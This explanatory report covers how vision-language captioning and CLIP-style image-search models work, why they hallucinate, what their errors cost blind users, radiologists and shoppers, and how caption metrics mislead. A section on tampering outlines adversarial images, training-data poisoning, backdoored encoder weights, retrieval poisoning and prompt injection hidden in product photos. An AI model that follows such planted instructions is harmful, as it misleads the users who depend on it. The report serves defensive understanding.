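# Reliability and Trustworthiness of Image-Captioning and Image-Retrieval Models in Real-World Use

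## How captioning, question-answering and image-search models work, and where they can be tampered with

Image captioning produces a written description of an image. Visual question answering (VQA) answers a question about an image, such as whether the carton in a photograph is past its date. Image retrieval ranks the images in a collection by how well they match a query, which may be text or another image. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use captions and answers in place of sight, and cannot see the picture well enough to check them. Shoppers use retrieval to search catalogues by description, and journalists use it to trace where a news photograph came from. Other AI systems act on the generated text without anyone looking at the picture.

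Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, now do most captioning and question answering. Image search mostly uses a simpler design with two encoders, which OpenAI popularized in 2021 with CLIP. Many VLMs use the image encoder of a CLIP-style model as their first stage.

### From a photograph to a sentence

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network (the projector) converts those lists into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the text.

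*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) studies Qwen3.8, a recent VLM, using a photograph of a pair of striped shoes and the question of how many white stripes are on the left one. The photograph is 1152 by 750 pixels. The encoder cuts it into about 3,400 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text so that similar things have similar lists. A stack of transformer layers, the kind of network that language models also use, then mixes information between patches, so that the numbers for a white patch also reflect the shoe around it. Finally, a merger joins each two-by-two block of patches into a single visual token covering 32 by 32 pixels, which gives roughly 850 tokens for the whole photograph.

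Other models compress images more. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, splits an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them into 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. Its successor, Gemma 4, has an adjustable cap of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

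Fine detail can disappear at this stage. The left shoe has four stripes that a person can see easily, but the pattern spans only two tokens, and the model answered three. When the AllSpark Team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, which adds no information, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model answered four. The team also tried to reconstruct the original pixels from the finished tokens with a very simple model called a linear decoder. For patterns that repeat more often than about once every 42 pixels, the decoder recovered less than half of the variation. A language model may extract more than a linear decoder can, so detail finer than this is not necessarily lost.

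The projector comes next. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, took the vision encoder of one model, Kimi K2.6, and attached it to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own. They trained only the projector in between, about 50 million parameters. Their formula for the result describes most VLMs:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

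Here *x* is the image, *q* the question and *a* the answer. *E* is the encoder, *P* the projector, emb(*q*) the embeddings of the question's words, and *f* the language model. The square brackets join the image's embeddings and the question's into one sequence, which the language model processes as if it were all words.

Most of the recognition happens before the language model processes the image. On a picture of a dog on grass, a simple classifier applied to the projector's output distinguished object from background with a score of 0.96 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), and the language model's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the vision side and that the language model mainly translates them into its own vocabulary.

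The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token of text being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid x, q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Each new token depends on both the picture and the tokens before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later tokens. If a caption starts "a man holding a", the model will name some object next, and nothing in the procedure requires it to check that the picture shows that object.

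### Why the text stays fluent when the evidence is weak

The language model learned to write from text, usually before it was trained on any images, so its prose is just as fluent when the visual tokens carry little information. A generated statement that the image does not support is called a hallucination, and it reads just like a correct one.

A model can score well above chance on questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions about pictures, on which random guessing scores 12.2%. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. On accounting questions in a related benchmark, where the picture contains figures that the question doesn't repeat, images raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. On art questions, accuracy was lower with the picture (56.7%) than without it (63.3%).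 The team also added noise to the pictures for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Moderate noise made no clear difference. Severe noise lowered accuracy by 21 points, about as much as the images had raised it, so the model kept answering with roughly the accuracy it had without images.

Commercial models do the same thing in a more alarming form. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of them questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and most did so in 90–100% of cases when given the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts. A failed upload has the same effect, so a user can get a description of a missing picture without any warning. These models date from late 2025, and their successors would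 need to be tested separately.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A vision-language model learns by raising the probability of the correct answer. The difference in training loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores images is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If most questions about bananas have the answer "yellow", a model can ignore the image with almost no increase in loss. Across ten domains, including chest X-rays and street signs, images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

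Their other explanation is that training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. The experiments favour this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models on blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the target answer, and unsupported answers fell sharply in all ten. As a diagnostic, they instead trained a model with a direct penalty for ignoring the image, and its rate of unsupported answers barely changed.

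The language model can also give a wrong answer when the picture is present and the encoder has captured the relevant fact, which is more common than a missing picture. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA, an early open VLM, on questions such as whether an image contains an elephant. The encoder on its own could detect the objects that the full model got wrong. Removing the image also changed the model's output much less when its answer had been wrong than when it had been right, which suggests that the wrong answers came from the language model's expectations.

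*ResVision* demonstrates this more clearly, using images with between 6 and 20 small shapes packed into a strip ten tokens wide. A linear classifier could always read the correct count from the visual tokens. The language model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but never when there were more.

It is less clear where the override happens. *FADE* (2026) traced 50 answers through a VLM's layers. The attention layers, which gather information from the image, pushed towards the correct answer whether or not the model's final answer was right. Some of the later feed-forward layers, which the paper identifies as the source of language habits, pushed the wrong way when the final answer was wrong. Only ten of the 50 answers were wrong, so this is weak evidence at most. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suspect two separate mechanisms,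 one in which the model answers from habits learned from text, and another in which it builds a false internal picture and answers from that. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, cleaning up the text in the training data could help only with the first mechanism.

The right fix for a VLM's wrong answer depends on the cause. Enlarging the photograph can recover lost detail, but it won't help if the model would have given the same answer without the photograph.

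### How image search works

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each produces a single embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

Training works on batches. Given *N* images and their *N* captions, the system compares every image with every caption, which makes *N*² pairs, of which *N* are true matches. It then adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs move closer together and mismatched pairs move apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*: cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Writing *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, the loss to minimise is

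$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term measures how well the model matches image *i* to its own caption among those in the batch, and the right-hand term measures how well it matches caption *i* to its own image. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two captions in the batch. At τ = 0.07, the correct caption gets about 77% of the probability, and training increases that share. SigLIP, a later variant from Google, instead scores each pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

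Before anyone searches a collection, the operator computes and stores an embedding for every image. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, calculates its cosine similarity with each stored embedding and lists the images from most to least similar. The query can be a sentence or a photograph, because the model maps both into the same embedding space.

This procedure always produces a top result, so a search for a green raincoat in a shop that stocks none still returns the nearest item, perhaps a green jumper. The operator can set a minimum similarity, but the training loss only rewards correct comparisons within a batch, so no particular cosine value indicates a match.

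Multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG) adds a VLM to such a search, so that the system retrieves images or documents and then answers a question from them. If a technician asks what a fault code on a pump means, the search finds the most similar pages among thousands of scanned manuals, and the VLM receives those pages with the question. The answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong page or because the VLM misread the right one. A wrong page also tends to resemble the right one, as when it comes from the manual for a different pump, which makes it harder for the VLM to reject. Ahmed and colleagues found that, of all the wrong images, their models most often answered from those in the right domain, even after being trained to refuse.

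### Why so many systems share an encoder

Training a good vision encoder takes a great deal of data and computing, and several good ones are free to download. Builders also want encoders trained with language. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared one such encoder with DINOv3, which learned from images alone. DINOv3 is excellent at purely visual tasks, but the VLM built on it learned slowly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 VLMs from 70 encoders and three small language models. They scored each encoder by whether the images it places close together have captions that the language model also places close together. That score correlated at 0.82 to 0.90 with the finished VLM's performance. CLIP-style training teaches roughly this agreement, which helps explain why builders keep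 choosing CLIP-style encoders.

Developers often reuse the SigLIP encoder and its successor, SigLIP 2. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3-VL's encoder by further training the published SigLIP 2 encoder, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 use the same SigLIP encoder. Question-answering and search models can share encoders too. IBM's model for retrieving document pages, described in *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), took its SigLIP 2 encoder from an IBM VLM. A weakness in a popular encoder can therefore reappear in products that seem unrelated. Shared encoders also give some reason to expect that transfer attacks will work, in which an altered image made with one model is used against another whose internals are unknown. However, further training changes an encoder, so how often these attacks succeed has to be tested.

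Future models may not use a shared encoder. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder and passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without encoders and found that those without performed worse at every size they tried. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the gap to close at about 10²² training operations, roughly a thousandth of what a current flagship model uses, but they expect captioning and reading text in images to need considerably more.

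### Reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier VLM in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations for its answers, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

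Reliability is how often a system's output is correct under the conditions of its use. This model is highly reliable on ReXVQA questions. It would probably do far worse in a hospital, where doctors don't phrase their questions the way the benchmark does, so its score doesn't establish that it would be reliable there.

A trustworthy system is one that people can justifiably rely on. Trustworthiness includes reliability, resistance to tampering and accurate reporting of uncertainty. This model is not trustworthy for reading X-rays, because its answer stays the same when one patient's film is swapped for another's, and it gives no sign that anything is wrong.

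Trust is a user's willingness to act on an output, and it can be higher or lower than the system merits. A doctor who saw the benchmark ranking and a few of those explanations could reasonably trust the model more than it merits, while another user might abandon a good system after one embarrassing mistake. Sighted users can often correct their trust by glancing at the picture. BLV users usually can't, so their trust depends more on the information the system gives about its uncertainty.

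### Where someone can tamper with the output

Everything so far concerns honest mistakes. Someone who wants a false output has four places to work.

| Where | What the attacker does | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input image | Alters a picture, often invisibly to people, so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example) | The caption, answer or search ranking for that picture |
| Training data | Adds or changes examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants (data poisoning) | Every copy of the trained model |
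| Supplied model weights | Tampers with a finished model that others download, for example by hiding a backdoor: behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen sign, the trigger | Everyone who builds on that file |
| Searchable collection | Adds an image or document so that a search returns it, or it misleads the answer, when it should not (retrieval poisoning) | Search results and multimodal RAG answers; the model itself is intact |

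Attacks vary greatly in the access they require. An attacker who alters an input needs control of only one picture. The encoder is the natural target because most of the recognition happens there. By shifting the encoder's output, an attacker can cause the language model to produce a fluent description of the wrong thing without modifying the language model itself.

Training data is exposed to tampering because so much of it comes from the open web. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team collected image–text pairs from websites and had an older Qwen model rewrite the captions. Rewriting may remove some planted falsehoods, but the older model used the original text as well as the image, so it could also repeat false claims in the new captions.

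Tampering with a model's weights affects the most systems when many of them use the same file, as they do with shared encoders. How easily an image collection can be tampered with depends on who can add to it. A museum's archive has a few trusted contributors, but a marketplace accepts pictures from any seller. One seller could upload an adversarial hub, an image altered so that the search returns it for many unrelated queries.

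"Poisoning" strictly means tampering with the training data or the searchable collection, but writers also use it loosely for any planted false output, including one caused by a single altered photograph. The loose usage makes it harder to tell what needs fixing. A poisoned model needs to be retrained or replaced, and a poisoned collection needs the planted item removed. If the cause is one altered photograph, both the model and the collection may be sound.

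Attackers can also hide instructions in an image, which security researchers call prompt injection. An attacker might write, in small or faint print on a product photograph, that any AI system should describe the item as safe for children. Unlike an adversarial example, which makes the model misread the picture, this attack works because the model reads the instruction correctly and follows it. VLMs are vulnerable because they learn to take tasks from pixels. Lee and colleagues, for instance, trained their projector on mathematics problems that appeared only inside images, with a text prompt that just asked the model to solve the problem shown. The two attacks need different defences, since a filter that looks for unnatural pixel patterns is not designed to catch ordinary lettering. An attacker can also combine methods, for example by writing an instruction on a document and planting it in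 a collection.

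## Working out what an error costs in each use

An image system that is wrong one time in twenty might be fine for finding a sofa and dangerous for reading the dose on a medicine bottle. The reliability a system needs therefore depends on the use, and a rough estimate of what its errors will cost gives a way to set it:

$$C = N \times e \times u \times c$$

*N* is the number of uses and *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. *u* is the share of those wrong outputs that people act on without noticing the mistake, and *c* is the average cost when that happens. Accuracy tests measure only *e*. The other terms depend on who uses the system and for what, and *c* can easily differ by a factor of a thousand between two uses of the same model.

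| Use | Who acts on the output | Can they check it? | What a wrong output can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading labels and letters | A BLV person | Only with another person or a second tool | A wrong dose, a missed appointment |
| Alt text on web pages | Every visitor who uses a screen reader | Rarely, though the page's author could | A misunderstood chart, a wrong link |
| Drafting medical image reports | A radiologist, then the treating doctor | Yes, the radiologist has the image | A missed illness, needless treatment |
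| Product search | A shopper | Usually, by looking at the results | Another search, a returned parcel, a lost sale |
| Checking news photographs | A journalist or a reader | A trained journalist can, most readers can't | A false story, or a real photograph dismissed as fake |

### Reading labels and letters

The most direct evidence on harm comes from the survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire*. Between July 1 and October 15, 2025, the Foundation surveyed 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally, 1,070 with disabilities and 665 without. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers of the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read out text in them. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted and had other disabilities, and 164 had no disabilities.

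Of the blind and low-vision users, 93% used AI to read text, 78% to describe photographs, 78% to describe scenes, and 76% to identify details of objects, such as what is in a can. 39% used it for videos. Among sighted users, 60% used AI to read text, 44% to describe scenes, 42% to describe photographs and 40% to describe videos.

BLV users also relied on it much more often: 51% used it at least once a day, 36% weekly and 15% less than once a week. The published figures for sighted users are 9%, 28% and 73%. These add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, but daily use was clearly much rarer among sighted users.

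Ninety people said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them: 61 BLV users (21% of that group), 14 sighted people with disabilities and 15 people without disabilities (about 9% of each group). These percentages don't account for how often each person uses the tools. Someone who uses a tool every day will meet more errors than someone who uses it once a month, even if both are equally good at spotting them. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two further reasons for the gap: BLV users often can't check an answer by looking, and some of them use the tools for medical and financial papers. The survey can't separate these three explanations.

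One participant asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." Another used AI to complete tax forms that a screen reader could not read, and would have made serious filing mistakes if they had not checked the information with a person.

Both of these people caught the error. Chewing a cream makes no sense, but the same answer about a bottle of tablets would have sounded reasonable. A wrong appointment date in a hospital letter is just as plausible as the right one. People can't report mistakes they never discovered, so the survey misses some of the harm, but some of the 90 may have counted near misses like these. The 21% is good evidence that errors matter to BLV users, but it can't be used as an estimate of *e* or *u*.

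Asking a person to confirm the answer lowers *u*, but many users would prefer not to show a person private papers such as bank statements. If the AI tool didn't save or share the images, 60% of users would rather have it read sensitive material than have a person do so. If it shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of the others would still choose the AI.

### Why ratings of accuracy can mislead

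Users' ratings of accuracy seem to be an easy way to estimate *e*. Of the visual-description users, 8% called the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate, and 4% weren't sure. Disabled users were more positive than nondisabled users, with 59% choosing "mostly accurate" compared with 52%.

For automatic speech captions, which turn spoken words into text, the order reversed. 50% of disabled users rated them mostly accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same contrast in March, from a slightly different sample. Neither report gives a cause, so what follows is inference.

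Blind and low-vision (BLV) users often can't check a description against the picture, and undetected errors don't lower user ratings. In 2025, a panel of 32 experts convened by the American Foundation for the Blind predicted that AI picture descriptions could contain errors that users would not notice.

This can't be the whole explanation, because deaf people can't compare captions with the speech either. But only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. The other 473 could hear, so many of them could notice a wrong word. Caption errors also tend to be visible in the text, as when a sentence stops making sense, whereas a VLM's hallucinations read smoothly. Finally, caption users can often compare automatic captions with ones made by people, which 67% of the disabled users preferred, while a BLV person holding an unlabelled can may have no other description.

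If this is right, users will overrate a system most when they are least able to check its output. A developer who sees high satisfaction among blind and low-vision users still has to measure the error rate on those users' photographs.

### Alt text on web pages

Alt text is the written description that a screen reader speaks in place of an image. The page's author chooses it, and a single mistake affects every visitor who relies on the description because they can't see the image. The author has the image and knows why it is there, so they could usually correct a bad description in seconds, but they have little to lose by leaving it.

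The accessibility organisation WebAIM counted an average of 66.6 images per home page in 2026, and more than one in four of those images had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. Most publishing systems now offer a button that sends an image to a VLM and inserts its description directly into the page (Disability World, 2026).

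Whether a generated description helps depends on what the page would otherwise contain. Nearly half of the images without alt text are also links, and a screen-reader user can do very little with an unlabelled link, so even a mediocre description may be an improvement. A false description hardly matters for a decorative photograph, but for a chart it can be worse than none, because a visitor who finds no description at least knows to ask. Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs LLM-Generated Alt Text for STEM Image Accessibility*, found that models' descriptions of scientific images were often fluent but lacked essential structural details that people's descriptions conveyed.

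The American Foundation for the Blind argues that AI should suggest alt text and a person should make the final decision. That is clearly right for charts, diagrams and instructions, but harder to insist on for an archive of 50,000 old event photographs that nobody will ever describe by hand.

### Drafting reports on medical images

Radiologists are much better placed than web visitors to catch errors, because they have the image and the training to read it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares reviewing an AI-drafted report to a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's. The amount of correction needed varies enormously between models.

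In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five medical VLMs each write reports on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists then rated these reports and the hospital's original ones without knowing who or what had written them. A miss counts as serious if the rater judged it both unacceptable and clinically significant.

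| Report written by | Serious misses (of 1,434 ratings) | Hallucinations (of 1,425 ratings) | Rated clearly written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIRead | 76 (5.3%) | 4 (0.3%) | 82.9% |
| Radiologists | 200 (13.9%) | 1 (0.1%) | 78.1% |
| MedGemma | 241 (16.8%) | 77 (5.4%) | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 352 (24.5%) | 248 (17.4%) | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 371 (25.9%) | 175 (12.3%) | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 616 (43.0%) | 157 (11.0%) | 88.0% |

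The hallucination column counts only statements that no single frontal X-ray could support, such as a comparison with an earlier film. Reporting a collapsed lung that isn't there counts as an ordinary error. Clear writing did not indicate accuracy. Lingshu had the most serious misses and reported none of the nine collapsed lungs in the sample, yet raters found its prose clearer than the radiologists'.

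There is reason for some caution about AIRead's lead over the radiologists. At least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai, and a national doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload during part of the period. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen a CT scan before finalising their reports, which would have helped them.

A hospital also needs to know which errors radiologists will miss when they check the drafts. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2 from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of its drafts and 3.0% of the original reports. When three senior radiologists reviewed the flagged cases again, the figures fell to 3.1% and 1.2%. The gap in percentage points barely changed, but the drafts' rate was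 now about two and a half times that of the original reports, up from about one and a half times.

The drafts' main weakness was omitting findings. At least one was missing from 12.7% of the drafts, against 8.0% of the originals, while mistakes within sentences were about equally common (12.3% and 11.0%). An omission is probably harder to catch than a false statement, because nothing in the draft draws the radiologist's attention to it. Sharma and colleagues expect radiologists to verify every finding before signing, but they didn't test whether people reading an AI draft do so, and results from mammography give reason to doubt it. On mammograms where an AI tool had missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the tool and 71% without it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

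Many errors in medical reports would do no harm even if nobody caught them. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors meant to be clinically significant, and four radiologists then marked up the reports. The radiologists judged only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged to be significant. A count of errors can therefore wrongly rank a model that makes many trivial mistakes below one that makes a few dangerous ones.

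### Searching for products and checking news photographs

Most product-search errors are obvious and do little harm. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) reports search logs in which shoppers uploaded a picture, asked for a jumpsuit and got dresses. A sighted shopper sees this at once and tries again. For the shop, the harm comes from volume. *Beyond Text* (2026), on home-decor search, describes thousands of queries per second, at which even a slight loss of relevance adds up. Walmart launched its first visual search on only part of its traffic, according to *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (2026). This cautious approach also limits *N* while the shop learns how much harm the errors do.

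Some search errors go unnoticed. If a suitable lamp is in stock but never appears in the results, the shopper doesn't know to look for it, and the seller loses the sale without learning why. A phone charger with the wrong voltage may also look identical to the right one. For BLV shoppers, *u* is closer to its value for reading labels.

The missing-result problem is more serious for a journalist checking a photograph. If image search doesn't find the original, the photograph may be new, or the search may have failed. A trained checker knows this and looks for other evidence, but a reader who asks a chatbot may not. In tests described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), chatbots gave the correct place, date and photographer in only 14 of 280 answers.

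The harm from misjudging whether a photograph is real depends on the audience. A wrong answer given to one reader misleads one person, but a newsroom that publishes it misleads everyone who sees the story. RNZ (2025) reported that a fake photograph a Philippine web developer made "for fun" drew over a million views. The opposite mistake, calling a real photograph fake, can discredit evidence of an attack or a disaster.

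### From the cost to the required reliability

Suppose a shop's product search and an app that reads medicine labels both have an error rate of 4%, a figure invented for this example.

| | Product search | Medicine labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses (*N*) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate (*e*) | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong outputs | 4,000 | 40 |
| Share unnoticed (*u*) | 10% | 50% |
| Unnoticed errors | 400 | 20 |
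| Average cost of each (*c*) | $5 | $2,000 |
| Total cost (*C*) | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost per use | $0.02 | $40 |

The label reader has a hundredth of the uses and costs twenty times as much. To turn this into a requirement, choose the highest acceptable cost per use, *b*, and solve for the error rate:

$$e_{\max} = \frac{b}{u \times c}$$

With *b* at $0.10, product search can be wrong up to 20% of the time, while the label reader can be wrong at most 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 uses. An error rate that low is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000, a tester would need the model to read about 30,000 labels without a mistake.

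Lowering *u*, the share of errors that go unnoticed, is often more realistic. If the app also scanned the barcode and compared the answer with a pharmacy's record, and this cut *u* from 50% to 1%, the permitted error rate would rise to 0.5%. *u* has to be measured by watching real users, since even experts miss many errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%).

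The formula omits errors that people notice, which is harmless for medicine labels but not for shopping. If each of the 3,600 shoppers who spot a bad result loses 50 cents' worth of time, the total cost rises by $1,800, nearly doubling, and the permitted error rate falls from 20% to about 10.5%.

The value of *b* should reflect what the user would do without the system. A BLV person alone in the evening might reasonably accept a fair chance of opening the wrong soup but almost no chance of taking the wrong tablets, so the same app needs a separate limit for each task.

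*c* is the hardest term to estimate because rare disasters can account for most of it. The $2,000 average could come from one unnoticed error in 1,000 causing $2 million of harm while the rest cost nothing. At the rates above, that is one disaster in every 50,000 uses, so the developer could easily run the app for 10,000 uses without seeing any harm and conclude that it was safe.

An attacker who tampers with an image can make the averages irrelevant. For the targeted label, *e* becomes the attack's success rate. The attacker will also aim for an error that is plausible and damaging, so *u* and *c* are likely to be far above their usual values.

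## Measuring the accuracy of captions, answers and search results

The error rate *e* in the cost formula depends on what the tester counts as an error. Most automatic measures would give a high score to a caption that names the right medicine but the wrong dose, because researchers designed these measures to compare models on photographs of everyday scenes. Many of those photographs come from COCO, a Microsoft collection in which people outlined 80 kinds of objects and wrote several captions for each picture.

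### Comparing a caption with human descriptions

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed scoring a caption by its agreement with the descriptions that several people gave of the same picture. CIDEr splits every description into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. An n-gram gets more weight if few pictures in the collection have it in their descriptions, so "unicycle" counts for more than "a". For a caption *c* and *m* human descriptions *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

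$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c,S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

where *g*ⁿ lists the weights of a text's n-grams of length *n*. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two texts have the same n-grams in the same proportions.

Suppose the human description of a label is "take two tablets every eight hours" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, every n-gram has equal weight.

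| Caption | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take two tablets every four hours | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| swallow 2 tablets three times a day | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first caption gives double the correct dose but scores 0.57, while the second caption, which is correct, scores 0.04. Real weights would change both figures, but the correct caption could not score above 0.25 because it shares only the word "tablets" with the reference.

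A model's caption can score higher than an accurate one even when it mentions an object that isn't in the picture. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), one model produced the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The picture has no bench, yet this caption scored 0.87, while another model's accurate "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54. The mention of sitting probably matched some of the human descriptions.

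Training a model to maximise CIDEr can make it less accurate. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models trained with and without CIDEr as the target. Three of them named objects that weren't in the image in a larger share of captions when trained on CIDEr. The largest rise was from 8.4% to 13.6%, in a model whose average CIDEr score improved from 107.6 to 117.2 on the larger scale used for published averages.

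### Comparing a caption with the picture

*CLIPScore* (2021) removed the need for human descriptions by using CLIP itself as the judge. CLIP embeds the image and the caption, and the score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by 2.5:

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

CLIPScore can range from 0 to 2.5, according to *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025). A cosine similarity of 0.30 between the image and caption embeddings gives a score of 0.75. In the original experiments, CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than CIDEr did, and it also worked well for rating alt text. It was weaker on news captions, which depend on context that the picture doesn't show, such as the name of a local councillor.

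CLIPScore is also a poor check on doses. It represents the whole caption as a single embedding, which probably changes very little when "eight" becomes "four". If the captioning model uses a CLIP-style encoder, CLIPScore may also miss the same fine details that the model missed. The original CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text, so longer captions have to be cut off.

A related test, used in *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023), searches for pictures using each caption as the query and counts how often the picture it was written for ranks first. This penalises vague captions such as "a dog", which fit hundreds of pictures. However, the search still relies on CLIP embeddings.

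### Counting objects that aren't there

Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to catch errors like the invented bench. It has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

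A program looks for words that refer to any of COCO's 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It treats an object as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Here are the two captions from above and an invented third one, supposing that the picture has no fountain either:

| Caption | Objects counted | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
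| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A woman is talking on a cell phone | person, cell phone | none |
| A woman talking on a cell phone beside a fountain | person, cell phone | none |

One of the seven objects is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 14%, and one of the three captions contains it, so CHAIRₛ is 33%. These scores leave out the fountain because COCO has no such category. Someone checking by hand would count it as a second hallucination, making two of eight objects (25%) and two of three captions (67%).

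CHAIR also does not check colours, numbers, positions or written text. A caption that describes a bottle of 50 mg tablets as "a bottle of 500 mg tablets" gets a perfect score of zero, because the bottle is in the image.

Scores also depend heavily on how much the model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same pictures. The average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIRₛ rose from 33% to 63%. On CHAIRᵢ, LLaVA did slightly better than a rival model with the first instruction and slightly worse with the second.

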